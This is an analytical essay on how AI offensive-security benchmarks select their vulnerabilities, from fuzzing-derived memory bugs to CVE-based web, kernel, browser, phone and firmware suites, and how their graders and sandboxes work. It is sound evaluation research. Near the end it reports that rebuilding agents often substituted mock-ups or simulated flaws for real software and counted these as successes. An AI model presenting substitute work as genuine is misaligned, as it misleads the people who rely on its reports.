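Most Rust and Python bugs would fail ARVO's requirement for a security label. OSS-Fuzz labels fewer than 10% of Rust bugs as vulnerabilities, compared with roughly 23% of C and C++ bugs. Python's share is also low, and 79% of its bugs are control-flow errors, a category that includes failed internal checks and runaway recursion. In Go, about half of the crashes in a typical project don't recur reliably, so they would fail ARVO's requirement that bugs be reproducible.

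Java is most likely absent from ARVO because ARVO covers only C and C++. The factors above don't explain its absence. Nearly half of Java bugs (46.3%) are labeled as vulnerabilities, a higher share than in any other language. Applied to all 2,339 Java bugs, that share would give more than 1,000 candidates, most of which should recur reliably. Almost all are of medium severity, but ARVO doesn't select by severity.

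Fuzzing can also find flaws other than memory errors, as Java shows. Of the six languages, only Java has crashes from failed protection mechanisms, such as a security exception. A fuzzer can report other kinds of flaws if someone writes a check that recognises them, but general-purpose checks are easier to write for memory errors than for violations of a particular application's rules.

### Bugs that fuzzers reach

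Even among memory bugs in C and C++, the OSS-Fuzz collection isn't a random sample, because a fuzzer finds bugs only in code that its inputs reach. Shirai and colleagues found that fuzz targets ran less than 10% of newly changed code in the median C or C++ project. Bugs in the rest could not enter a fuzzing-based suite until a later input reached them, although a person reviewing the source could examine that code at any time.

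The fuzz targets also determine what kind of software is in the collection. A fuzz target is easy to write for a function that decodes a file, but much harder to write for a program that expects a user to log in and click through several screens. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their projects mainly process structured inputs, such as images and documents, and that this may limit the variety of software.

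Xiaogang Zhu and Marcel Böhme analysed about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs and found that recent code changes had introduced about 77% of them, according to Shirai and colleagues' summary of their 2021 results. The share is high partly because daily testing catches new mistakes quickly. A suite built from OSS-Fuzz reports may therefore have few of the old flaws that survive years of fuzzing until a person finds them.

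Fuzzers also tend to find shallow bugs before deep ones, because a program that crashes early never runs the code further on. In an experiment with ARVO, Mei and colleagues tried to put 177 old bugs from ghostpdl, a document-processing project, back into a single version of the code, and succeeded with 45. In 63 of the 132 failures, a shallower bug crashed the program before the input could reach the deeper one. Developers do fix shallow bugs, so under continuous fuzzing these bugs may delay the discovery of deeper ones more than they prevent it.

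AI agents search for bugs differently from fuzzers, and the end-to-end tests in CyberGym-E2E give some idea of how much fuzzers miss. The agent receives source code but no description of the bug, and it has to crash the program, repair the flaw and keep the project's existing tests working. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this in 65.9% of the tasks, but in only 22.2% of the tasks did its repair also stop the fuzzer's original input from crashing the program. In about two-thirds of its successes, it had probably found a different bug or a different result of the same mistake. Those bugs still had to trigger a sanitizer to count, so the test covers more memory bugs but no other bug classes.

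### What CyberGym-E2E changes

Wang and colleagues write that CyberGym's focus on memory safety "may not capture the full landscape of security vulnerabilities", and they attribute that focus to their reliance on sanitizers. They propose adding logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses, more languages, and web and mobile applications.

CyberGym-E2E, from an overlapping team, doesn't make those additions. It has 920 tasks from 139 projects, and its main change is to test a broader set of skills by having agents find, trigger and repair a bug in one run. Based on the project languages Shi and colleagues list, 919 tasks are in C or C++ and one is in Swift. It still uses a sanitizer to judge results, and Shi and colleagues still describe its scope as memory bugs.

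CyberGym-E2E's tasks are also concentrated in fewer projects than CyberGym's. The ten largest projects supply 463 tasks (50.3%), and Ghostscript alone supplies 92. By the inverse Simpson index, CyberGym-E2E has about 28 effective projects, compared with CyberGym's 46.

Extra selection steps probably contribute to this. Each task needs tests that were written by the project's developers and cover the vulnerable code, so that a repair can be checked for breaking anything. An AI agent had to get those tests running, and a person then reviewed them. These steps cut about 1,200 candidates to 615 tasks, and the team later expanded the suite to 920. Requiring tests favours well-tested projects, and once a project's tests work, adding more of its bugs should be easier than starting on a new project.

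Shi and colleagues plan to add Python, Java, Rust and Go using CVE records and GitHub's vulnerability databases. They say their framework can use any check that a program can run, so it isn't permanently limited to flaws that a sanitizer detects. But each new class of flaw will need its own check, and the new sources won't routinely supply a crashing input as OSS-Fuzz does.

### The case for using fuzzing bugs

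Despite the skew, OSS-Fuzz is a sensible source for a benchmark of memory bugs because it has enough of them to reveal small differences between agents. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the margin of error for a 20% success rate is about 2 percentage points either way, compared with 12 points on a 40-task suite. These margins are calculated as if the tasks were independent, so the real ones are wider when many tasks come from the same project.

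These suites use code from real, often large projects. The median CyberGym task has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, so the agent has to search through a lot of code unrelated to the bug.

Fuzzing keeps finding new bugs, so researchers can test whether a model has memorised old reports. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other three models did slightly better on the newer bugs. The test covered only 88 to 142 newer bugs per model, so it could easily miss a modest effect, but the results don't suggest that memorisation explains most of the successes.

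With automatic grading, nobody also has to judge how convincing an answer looks, but errors in the underlying records can still affect the result. Mei and colleagues found incorrect data in 14.5% of the OSS-Fuzz records they examined. In one case, OSS-Fuzz credited the fix for a bug in libheif, an image library, to a README change made nearly two years before the developers fixed the bug. More than 300 bugs marked as fixed still crashed the newest version of the software.

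ARVO corrects many of these errors. From manual checks, Mei and colleagues estimate that it identifies the right fix 89.4% of the time. When it is wrong, it has usually picked a change that stops the saved input from reaching the bug but leaves the bug in place. In CyberGym, an agent that reached such a bug by another route could crash both the vulnerable and "fixed" versions and fail the task, so these errors probably lower scores more often than they raise them. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes from the agents' own inputs and replaced the "fixed" versions with later ones.

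CyberGym also tested whether agents that reproduce known bugs can find unknown ones. Agents using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the latest versions of 431 projects and found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common, and GPT-5 also scored higher on the benchmark. This is good evidence that CyberGym measures a skill that is useful outside its own tasks. However, OSS-Fuzz already supported all 431 projects and sanitizers again detected the crashes, so the evidence covers only new bugs of the same kind in the same kind of software.

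## Why suites built from CVE records hold PHP and Python web applications

A team that starts from CVE records has no fuzzer to supply a crashing input, so it has to pick flaws that people can rebuild by hand and check in some other way. Zhu and colleagues used a few simple rules to choose the flaws for CVE-Bench, and 32 of the 40 tasks are in PHP or Python. The rules explain part of that result, and the rest comes from the supply of CVE records, which leans towards WordPress plugins and, more recently, AI tools.

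### CVE-Bench's rules, one at a time

Zhu and colleagues considered all CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. Gamblin (2025), who analyses CVE data at Cisco, counted 40,009 CVEs in 2024, including 5,010 in May, the busiest month. If the first half of June matched the year's average of 108 a day, the team started with about 6,500 CVEs and kept 0.6% of them. The team didn't publish how many CVEs each rule removed, so the effects below are estimates.

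The severity rule, which keeps only critical CVEs, probably removed the most CVEs. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 3,984 of the 48,185 CVEs in 2025 were critical, or about 8%. At that rate, about 540 CVEs in the window would have qualified. The rule also changes the mix of bugs by removing most cross-site scripting flaws, which usually get a medium score, partly because a victim has to open the affected page. Cross-site scripting was the most common weakness label in 2024, with 15.56% of CVEs, according to *2024 CVE Data Review and Insights* (2025).

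The next rule keeps only web applications, which excludes desktop programs, phone apps, kernels and most of the C and C++ software in CyberGym. A C program can still qualify if it accepts web requests, as Fluent Bit does, but few C programs do. This is the main reason CVE-Bench has only one clear memory bug.

The team then kept only free and open-source software, which excludes commercial products, including some made for WordPress. For example, CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of May 13, 2024* (2024) lists a flaw in XStore Core, published on 17 May with a score of 9.8. CVE-Bench includes four other WordPress flaws from that day but not this one. XStore is a paid theme, which would be enough to exclude it. The rule probably affects Java and C# the most, because companies often use them for business software that they don't publish. CVE-Bench has one task in Java and none in C#.

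Another rule excludes flaws tied to one platform, such as Windows. It probably removed few CVEs, since most open-source web applications run on Linux, but some of those were important. CVE-2024-4577, a critical flaw in how PHP handles web requests on Windows servers, was published on 9 June 2024 and isn't among the tasks.

Finally, the team dropped every CVE that it couldn't reproduce. Each of the 40 tasks took 5 to 24 hours of work, or 200 to 960 hours in total. When nobody had published a proof of concept, the team worked from the description and any patch. Outsiders can usually read a patch only if the software is open source, so the open-source rule and the reproduction rule favour many of the same programs.

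Applications with a familiar structure also have an advantage because they take less work to set up. A small payroll program in PHP needs a web server and a database, just as WordPress does, so benchmark builders can reuse much of the set-up. Luo and colleagues found some evidence of this when they automated the set-up work. Their system succeeded 6% more often on tasks with two containers than on tasks with one, even though two should be harder. They explain that 83% of the two-container tasks paired an application with a database in a standard way, while the single containers often held memory bugs in C and C++ programs.

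### Why web attacks are easy to check

A benchmark needs a program that can decide whether an attack worked. For memory bugs, a sanitizer does this from inside the compiled program. CVE-Bench's grader can leave the application's code alone, because most of the eight attack goals change something that is easy to observe:

| Goal | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Knock the site offline | Whether the home page still loads |
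| Create a file | Whether a file exists at a set location |
| Change the database | Whether the checksum of a table has changed |
| Read files or the database | Whether the agent has uploaded the right contents |
| Log in as administrator | The time of the administrator's last login |
| Gain higher privileges | The access level of an ordinary account |
| Make the server send a forbidden request | Whether a second server received it |

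These checks work for both a PHP shop and a Python chatbot, with small changes for each application. They also narrow the selection further, because Zhu and colleagues matched every reference exploit to one of the eight goals. A flaw with some other effect, such as weak encryption that exposes a few messages, would be hard to include. The team did not make file deletion a separate goal because deleting important files often takes the site offline anyway.

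The grader needs access to the application's files and database, and it runs in the same container. This is simple to arrange for open-source software on Linux, but an outside team testing a phone or a vendor's own cloud service would have to find another way to see what the attack had changed.

### Who supplies the records

WordPress is written in PHP, and site owners extend it with plugins from many outside developers. *State of Vulnerabilities 2026*, a report by the security company Mondoo, found 96% of WordPress flaws in plugins, 4% in themes and only seven flaws in WordPress itself.

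Wordfence, Patchstack and WPScan issue nearly all CVE identifiers for this software, according to Wordfence's *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025). Wordfence and Patchstack gained the right to issue identifiers in June 2021, according to jericho.blog's *what do 2025 cve numbers mean* (2026). In 2025, Patchstack issued more CVEs than any other organisation, with 7,007, or 14.5% of the year's total.

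Three sources give similar figures for the WordPress share of all CVEs, though no single count gives that share. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) and *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) count flaws in the company's own database. Mondoo adds up the CVEs that Patchstack and Wordfence issued. The total number of CVEs for early 2026 comes from Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026).

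| Period | WordPress flaws | All CVEs | WordPress share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8,223 | 40,009 | 20.6% |
| 2025 | 10,474 | 48,185 | 21.7% |
| January to March 2026 | 2,738 | 14,633 | 18.7% |

About one CVE in five concerned WordPress over this period. The figures behind this estimate are approximate, because Wordfence's database may include flaws without a CVE identifier and Mondoo's count leaves out WPScan. The share may have fallen since. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the number of WordPress flaws would have had to grow as quickly as the total for the share to hold.

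WordPress accounts for 11 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, or 27.5%, which is 7 percentage points above its share of all CVEs in 2024. Chance could easily produce that gap in a suite this small, so the number of WordPress tasks is close to what its share of CVEs would predict. The suite has so much PHP because another 13 tasks, about a third of the total, are in other PHP software.

WordPress has so many CVE records partly because people search hard for flaws in it. Patchstack and Wordfence specialise in WordPress security, and anyone can download a free plugin and read its code. A company's private web application might have just as many flaws, but outsiders can't inspect it and the company may never publish them. Many of the WordPress records still matter to attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links a rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress plugins.

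### Why small programs get critical scores

A little-known payroll program can belong in a suite of critical vulnerabilities because the CVSS base score doesn't take into account how many people use the software. It rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does to the affected system.

Flaws in web applications tend to score high on this scale because attackers can reach them over a network, and a missing check often lets someone in without a password. Of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, 21 score exactly 9.8. That is the usual score for a flaw that anyone can exploit remotely, without logging in or tricking a user, and that gives broad control over the program and its data. The flaws in the payroll, billing and stock programs all have this score, as do 10 of the 11 WordPress flaws.

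The small PHP programs are also easy to study. They are free and quick to install, and a single developer may have written them without a security review, so one person can find a flaw at home and report it. Gamblin describes growing numbers of such community reports at VulDB, which issued 2,210 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 1,419 in the same months of 2025. jericho.blog ranks VulDB second to Patchstack for 2025.

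Python AI tools, by contrast, are exposed because many of them load models, run code or open files at a user's request. An attacker who gets past the intended limits can quickly affect the whole server. All eight Python tasks in CVE-Bench fit this description. The reference attack creates a file on the server in six and reads files in the other two. Some of these tools also began as programs for one trusted user, and their developers may have added a web interface before strong access controls.

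Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, probably increase the number of CVE records for AI software. Lunary, an open-source platform for AI applications, has the most CVEs of any project in Ullah and colleagues' rebuilt collection, with 35 of the 428. The source material for the Lunary case they describe in detail included a bounty report.

### Whether a date window avoids sampling bias

In a talk about CVE-Bench, Daniel Kang, one of Zhu's co-authors, defended how the team chose its vulnerabilities. Earlier tests had suggested that AI agents could exploit a large share of real vulnerabilities, and Kang asked whether that meant they could find "60% of all vulnerabilities in the wild". The answer depends on whether the tested vulnerabilities are representative. Kang said the team took critical vulnerabilities in open-source software from a specific date range to avoid sampling bias.

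Taking every eligible CVE from a fixed period prevents researchers from picking flaws because they are famous, well documented or expected to be solvable by an agent. Kang also noted that success rates on CVE-Bench were lower than in earlier work, as one would expect if the earlier collections had been easier than average.

But the window only controls when a CVE appeared. The other rules still apply, and each one favours certain software. If half of the critical CVEs in a period concern closed-source products, a suite that admits only open-source software will contain none of them. A longer window would reduce the effect of chance but not this bias.

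The window also may not have fully prevented hand-picking. Zhu and colleagues write that the suite's 40 CVEs match the scale of Cybench, an earlier benchmark with 40 tasks. If the team stopped once it had enough, the order in which it tried the candidates would have affected which ones were included, but not if it tried every eligible CVE and exactly 40 worked. The published rules are consistent with both possibilities, and a count of the attempted CVEs would show which happened.

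Even as a sample of dates, six weeks is short, because organisations often publish CVEs in batches. Nineteen of the 40 tasks come from just three days: 14 May, 17 May and 6 June. The last of these supplied six of the eight Python tasks. Had the window closed on 5 June, nine days earlier, the same selection would have looked like this:

| Window | Tasks | PHP | Python | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
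| 1 May to 14 June | 40 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 May to 5 June | 26 | 65% | 4% | 31% |

PHP leads regardless of the exact dates, but Python's share depends on them. Using the 20% to estimate how common Python flaws are among critical web CVEs means relying mostly on data from a single day.

The supply of CVEs also changes from year to year. Gamblin compared the first four months of 2025 and 2026 and found that Patchstack's output fell from 3,219 CVEs to 1,828, while GitHub's rose from 785 to 4,313. Much of GitHub's increase came from assigning CVE identifiers to older security notices that had lacked them. A suite built by the same rules from early 2026 CVEs would therefore have drawn on fewer WordPress plugins and more open-source packages, some with flaws that had been known for years, even if the software people run had not changed.

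### How rebuilding changes the mix

Ullah and colleagues published the mix of software before and after excluding what their automated system, CVE-GENIE, couldn't rebuild. Their data offers a way to measure how much of the skew comes from this last step, which can't be determined from CVE-Bench's records.

CVE-GENIE uses several AI agents to collect the CVE record, patch and advisory, install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and write a separate program to check the exploit. Other agents review the results and reject fakes, such as a mock-up of the software used instead of the real software. Each CVE had a limit of $5 and 45 minutes per attempt, and the system made up to three attempts.

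The 841 CVEs that went in were already a narrow selection. They date from June 2024 to May 2025, a period with well over 40,000 CVEs, so about 98% had dropped out before any rebuilding began. Ullah and colleagues required public source code, and they used only flaws with a public patch so that their exploits would be safer to release. Rebuilding then removed about half of what was left:

| Type of software | CVEs in | Rebuilt | Success rate | Share of input | Share of output |
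|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 383 | 171 | 44.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Libraries and frameworks | 224 | 163 | 72.8% | 26.7% | 38.1% |
| AI platforms | 38 | 22 | 57.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Desktop applications | 34 | 6 | 17.6% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Operating systems and runtimes | 31 | 15 | 48.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Embedded and networking | 27 | 11 | 40.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Mobile applications | 7 | 2 | 28.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
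| Four other types | 95 | 38 | 40.0% | 11.3% | 8.9% |

The published counts by type add up to 839 instead of 841, and the shares here use the smaller total. The change in any row follows from a simple formula:

share of output = share of input × (success rate for that type ÷ overall success rate).

A type of software keeps its share only if its rebuild success rate matches the overall rate, which was 51.0%. Libraries had a success rate of 72.8%, so the formula raises their share from 26.7% to 38.1% (26.7% × 72.8 ÷ 51.0). Desktop applications had a success rate of 17.6%, so their share falls by about two-thirds, from 4.1% to 1.4%.

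Web applications were the largest group at the start, but their share fell during rebuilding because their success rate was below average. Their large share of this collection therefore comes from the supply of CVE records and the earlier filters, not from the rebuilding step. The share of libraries rose because agents can often install a specific old version with a single command and trigger the flaw with a short script.

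The type of software seems to affect how often a flaw can be reproduced, even when the bug class is the same. CVE-GENIE reproduced 21 of 33 cross-site scripting flaws in libraries and 44 of 99 in web applications, but none of the seven in desktop applications. This may be partly because the system can use only a command line, while many web and desktop flaws require someone to click through a graphical interface. It also can't read a proof of concept given as a screenshot or video. A different tool might have different success rates. The result of zero out of seven is especially uncertain because the sample is so small.

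The system also rebuilds fewer CVEs when information is missing. Ullah and colleagues took 15 CVEs that it could rebuild reliably and withheld parts of the record. The system rebuilt 10 without the patch, 11 without the advisory and proof of concept, and 9 with only the CVE description. Well-documented projects are therefore more likely to reach the finished collection. Even so, 54% of the rebuilt CVEs had no public proof of concept, so agents can now reproduce many flaws that a person with limited time might have skipped.

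Memory bugs were only 3% of the input. Among the most common weakness types, CVE-GENIE rebuilt 8 of 13 heap overflows and 3 of 10 use-after-free bugs. Together, that is 48%, close to the overall rate. The numbers are small, but they suggest that memory bugs were scarce in the output mainly because few reached the pipeline. A suite built this way complements CyberGym but would be a poor replacement for it.

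### More languages, much the same targets

Automation can cover far more software than a team could rebuild by hand. CVE-GENIE's collection spans 141 weakness types and 22 languages, compared with six languages in CVE-Bench. But web applications and libraries make up 78% of the collection, up from 72% of the input CVEs. By the inverse Simpson index, its 11 types of software are only as diverse as 3.2 equally common types, slightly less than 3.5 for the input.

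Some of the less common labels are also broader than they look. The 15 rebuilt CVEs under "operating systems and runtimes" come from five projects. The collection includes 10 CVEs from CPython, the Python interpreter. If these are in that group, as the label suggests, they make up two-thirds of it, and results under the label would be weak evidence that an agent can attack operating systems.

CVE-Factory, the system behind LiveCVEBench, shows how a selection procedure can increase variety in one respect and restrict it in another. Luo and colleagues first gave each CVE a score for how easy it should be to reproduce. A public proof of concept or exploit adds 30 points and a patch adds 15. The technology adds or subtracts more. With both a proof of concept and a patch, otherwise similar flaws would score as follows:

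| Software | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Python program | 30 + 15 + 20 | 65 |
| WordPress plugin or other PHP program | 30 + 15 + 15 to 18 | 60 to 63 |
| C or C++ program | 30 + 15 + 2 to 5 | 47 to 50 |
| C or C++ program for Windows | 30 + 15 + 2 to 5 − 30 | 17 to 20 |
| Device firmware in C or C++ | 30 + 15 + 2 to 5 − 50 | −3 to 0 |

The second stage selects up to 100 CVEs a month. It reserves places for CVEs whose weakness types are on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous, then adds points for severity, for weakness types with few CVEs so far and for projects not yet in the sample. It gives no extra points for a new language or a new type of target. In the third stage, a language model removes near-duplicates and anything that won't run in a Linux container.

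These choices are sensible for a team that wants working tasks. Luo and colleagues had 7,152 new CVEs to consider for December 2025 alone, and many concerned hardware or software they couldn't obtain. But the choices also made firmware, Windows programs and iPhone apps unlikely to enter the suite, however good the agents became at rebuilding software.

Adding a new language is usually a small change for such a system. PHP, Go and Ruby programs can all run in Linux containers, and the agent mainly needs different installation commands. New bug classes are also manageable, because agents can write a separate test for each flaw. For a missing permission check in Lunary, CVE-GENIE's test added a record to the database, ran the exploit and confirmed that the record was gone.

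A new type of target may need another operating system, a graphical display, an emulated device or a copy of software that isn't public. When these are missing, agents may build a substitute. CVE-Factory reported success on 499 of 554 CVEs, but human reviewers rejected 187 of them. Of those 187, 94 used a mock-up of the software, in 42 cases because the real source was no longer available or cost money.

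The problem is worse for firmware. In *ReproBench*, five models tried to rebuild 30 firmware vulnerabilities from their CVE identifiers alone. They succeeded in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability, and in 45.3% of all runs the agent simulated the flaw instead of reproducing it on the real firmware. Better agents should raise that success rate, and the browser and image reading that Ullah and colleagues propose adding to their system would help with web and desktop flaws. But neither change would supply a firmware image that the manufacturer has withdrawn or the source code of a commercial product.

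## Why kernels, browsers, phones, firmware and closed-source software are scarce

Linux containers suit programs that run on an ordinary server, but other targets need a different kind of machine, very large builds, or files that a benchmark team has no right to share. Several groups still built suites for some of these targets in 2026, partly because agents are becoming saturated on older suites, meaning that their scores leave little room to show improvement. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system card for this reason.

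ExploitGym is the broadest of the newer suites, with three types of target:

| Target | Tasks | Where the bugs come from |
|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | CyberGym, plus flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects that fuzzing did not find |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser | 185 | Google's browser fuzzing service and reports from people |
| Linux kernel | 193 | A Google exploit competition and a kernel fuzzing service |

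So 42% of its tasks lie outside userspace. But the mix of languages barely changes, because V8 is written mainly in C++ and the Linux kernel mainly in C.

Even the userspace part differs from CyberGym. Wang and colleagues left out programs such as the mruby interpreter, whose normal input is a script that can already run system commands, because an agent could have reached the secret value without exploiting anything. The flaws that fuzzing did not find came without a triggering input, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each and checked it by hand. They dropped any flaw the model couldn't trigger.

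### Kernels

Containers share their host's kernel, so an agent attacking the kernel from inside one would be attacking the machine running the benchmark. A crash could stop the grader and every other task on that machine. A virtual machine avoids this because it boots its own kernel, which can be as old as the task requires.

Inside each of ExploitGym's virtual machines, a sandbox limits what the agent's process can do. The secret value is on a storage device that the process can read only after gaining kernel-level control.

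Well-documented bugs in the Linux kernel are fairly easy to find, much as they are for the userspace programs that OSS-Fuzz covers. Google's kernelCTF competition rewards researchers for working attacks on the kernel, and its public entries include the kernel image, build settings, exploit and a write-up. The fuzzing service syzbot supplies prebuilt kernels and programs that trigger the bugs it finds.

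Wang and colleagues cut each kernelCTF exploit down to a small program that triggers the flaw without completing the attack, so that agents wouldn't start with a working exploit. From syzbot, they took only severe memory bugs and data races, a kind of timing bug, and only those on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use. Most phones have ARM processors and their own hardware drivers, so the results provide little direct evidence about phone kernels.

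Every kernelCTF bug has already been exploited, but some syzbot bugs may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

A second suite, KEX-bench, adds Windows. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, built its 45 tasks by hand from 40 CVEs:

| System | CVEs | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
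|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 20 | 25 | Reveal a hidden kernel address (9), control which instruction runs next (6), read a marked block of kernel memory (6) or overwrite one (4) |
| Windows | 20 | 20 | Write a given value to a given kernel address (20) |

These are building blocks of an exploit. An agent can pass without taking over the machine, so solving a KEX-bench task is a smaller achievement than solving an ExploitGym kernel task.

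On Linux, each CVE has a container that builds the vulnerable kernel from source and runs it in a virtual machine. The suite can therefore still ship as containers, as long as the host allows them to launch virtual machines.

Each Windows task needs two virtual machines. One runs the vulnerable version of Windows, and the other runs a debugger connected to it over a network. A crashed kernel can't report what happened, but the debugger can still read its memory. For each task, the grader picks a new address and value, and the agent passes only if the debugger finds that value at that address. Saved disk snapshots return the target to a clean state after each attempt.

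Microsoft's licence is another obstacle because it prevents Jang and colleagues from redistributing the Windows images. They instead publish scripts that authorised users can run to build their own, which makes the suite harder to reproduce exactly than one with a container image that anyone can download.

KEX-bench covers only part of each kernel. Of its 20 Linux CVEs, 12 are in networking code and four are in BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel. The Windows CVEs are spread over 11 components. All the tasks concern low-level memory access, so the suite adds a new type of target but not the permission and injection flaws common in web applications.

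The Linux tasks may also overlap with ExploitGym's. At least 16 of the 20 Linux CVEs have exploits in the Google repository that holds the kernelCTF entries. A model that does well on both suites may therefore have solved some of the same bugs twice.

Automation can reduce the work of building kernel tasks, but less reliably than for web applications. Jang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the existing exploits for those 16 CVEs and asked it to turn them into tasks that the grader would accept. People had made 20 tasks from the same CVEs. The model matched nine of those tasks and produced seven others that also worked. It often chose a goal that was hard to reach from the exploit, or produced a crash where the grader required a specific change in memory.

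### Browsers

A JavaScript engine is the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. Unlike a kernel, it is an ordinary program and can run in a container. It is hard to get the inputs that trigger the bugs and to build so much software.

Google keeps the triggering inputs from its Chrome fuzzing service private, so Wang and colleagues used the tests that V8's developers had added when they fixed each bug. For bugs reported by people, the team required an attached file that could trigger the flaw. It then built the old version of V8 and checked that the input still worked. Of 403 candidates, 185 (46%) passed.

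This selection favours bugs that came with a good test or a detailed report. It also favours recent bugs, because the team used only reports from after V8's heap sandbox became a default in 2024. The sandbox stops a memory bug in the engine from reaching the rest of the program's memory. Older V8 bugs would have made a test with the sandbox switched on less meaningful.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) packages 41 bugs, all in V8, each with five builds of the vulnerable version and four of the fixed one. These builds let the grader measure which lines ran, detect memory errors, and compare the two versions. One bug takes up about 80 GB, so all 41 would take up roughly 3.3 TB if their images shared no files.

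Old browser code also depends on outside components that keep changing. Lee and Brumley pinned every dependency they identified to its version on a particular date, so that a future rebuild should produce the same program. A script uses a bug's identifier to find the relevant versions and write the build instructions, but the process still takes a lot of computing time and storage.

The two sets of V8 tasks ask for different things:

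| | ExploitGym's V8 tasks | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 185 | 41 |
| Given to the agent | A description and a triggering input | A description and the fix |
| Heap sandbox | Off in the main test | On |
| Result | Pass or fail | 16 separate steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code |
| Limit | One attempt of two hours | Three attempts of 300 turns each |

An agent could therefore have quite different success rates on the same bug in the two suites. A success rate for "V8 exploitation" means little without knowing which defences were active and what information the agent was given at the start.

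Both suites run V8 in d8, a small command-line program for testing the engine, rather than in a whole browser. In Chrome, a page's code runs in a separate process with few permissions, and an attacker who takes over that process usually has to escape it before controlling the computer. The d8 tests don't cover that escape, or bugs in the parts of a browser that lay out pages, play video or manage network connections.

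Lee and Brumley emphasise that they test V8 in its default release build, with its normal defences on. This is more realistic than testing it with the defences off, but V8 is only one component of Chrome.

According to Lee and Brumley, SEC-bench Pro, an extension of SEC-bench, includes the JavaScript engines V8 and SpiderMonkey, which Firefox uses. It too lacks a complete browser, and agents only have to trigger a bug, not exploit it.

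Chromium and Firefox both run on Linux, so a benchmark of whole browsers could run in containers. It would need larger builds and a grader that could follow an attack across several processes. Agents already find bugs in whole browsers outside benchmarks. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone apps, reports that Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release.

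### Phones

MobileCybench runs 13 open-source Android apps in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The emulator matters because some attacks use the messages that apps on a phone send one another or the files they share. These attacks can't take place in a test that contains only a web server.

For example, one of the tested agents discovered a flaw in Home Assistant, a home-automation app that reports the phone's location to a server. The server can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. Older versions of the app accepted location reports from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could make it appear that the owner had returned. The flaw now has a CVE identifier.

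A sanitizer couldn't have detected the attack because no memory error occurred. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote 495 checks of what should remain true in each app. For Home Assistant, one check reads the location stored on the server and reports a violation if an attack has changed it. In the tested runs, only checks written for a particular app detected any attacks, while general checks, such as whether the app had crashed, detected none.

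This approach includes permission flaws that fuzzing-based suites miss, but it took the team roughly 390 hours, or about 30 hours per app. That is more than CVE-Bench needed per vulnerability, although one set of checks can detect many different flaws.

In MobileCybench, agents search for any flaw that breaks one of the benchmark's checks instead of reproducing a list of known CVEs. The team could match successful attacks to 24 known flaws, but 23 of those became known while the team was building and running the benchmark. A score therefore measures how well agents find flaws in these 13 apps, not their success rate on published Android CVEs.

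The choice of apps was narrow too. Each app's licence had to allow the team to distribute modified copies and to decompile the app (turn the compiled program back into something like source code). Twelve of the apps also connect to servers, which the team had to run itself. Banking apps and large social networks would normally meet neither condition. Many of the chosen apps, such as Home Assistant, Nextcloud Talk and ownCloud, are for people who run their own servers.

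The team tested every app with and without its source code, and having the source raised the overall success rate only from 28.8% to 32.8%. An app's server and licence may therefore be bigger barriers to including it in a benchmark than missing source code.

Beneath its apps, a phone has an operating system, drivers and the software that starts the device, and an emulator may lack some of these. *Breaking Android with AI* (2025) used the Genymotion emulator for its tests. On every Android version tested, the emulator lacked both Fastboot, a mode for installing system software, and the recovery partition, which holds a small separate system for repairs and updates. Tests in that emulator couldn't cover attacks on either one.

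Real phones would solve this problem, but many have locks that stop owners from installing modified system software or returning to an older version, which a benchmark of past flaws requires. A suite would also need a way to restore each phone after an agent damaged its system.

iPhones are harder still. Apple doesn't publish the full source code of iOS, and its licence ties the system to Apple devices. MobileCybench covers only Android, and Wang and colleagues name iOS as a gap in ExploitGym. The usage figures that Zhang and colleagues cite put iOS at about 32% of mobile devices in August 2026, so Android results leave out a large part of the phone market.

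### Firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a router or camera. To attack it without buying the device, a team has to rehost it, which means running it in an emulator that imitates the device's hardware.

*FirmPilot* (2026) describes rehosting as still brittle across devices. According to *FirmCure* (2026), custom hardware is hard to imitate faithfully, so firmware often doesn't finish booting, and each case takes a lot of manual work to repair. Both papers propose using language models to do some of these repairs.

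A benchmark of known firmware flaws needs the exact vulnerable version, and that version has to run well enough for an attack to reach the flaw. Firmware files in general are not scarce, and *FirmPilot* was tested on 10,033 images from one collection and 1,122 from another. But even a tool that could run all Linux-based firmware would miss many devices, since *FirmCure* reports that 58% of devices use Linux.

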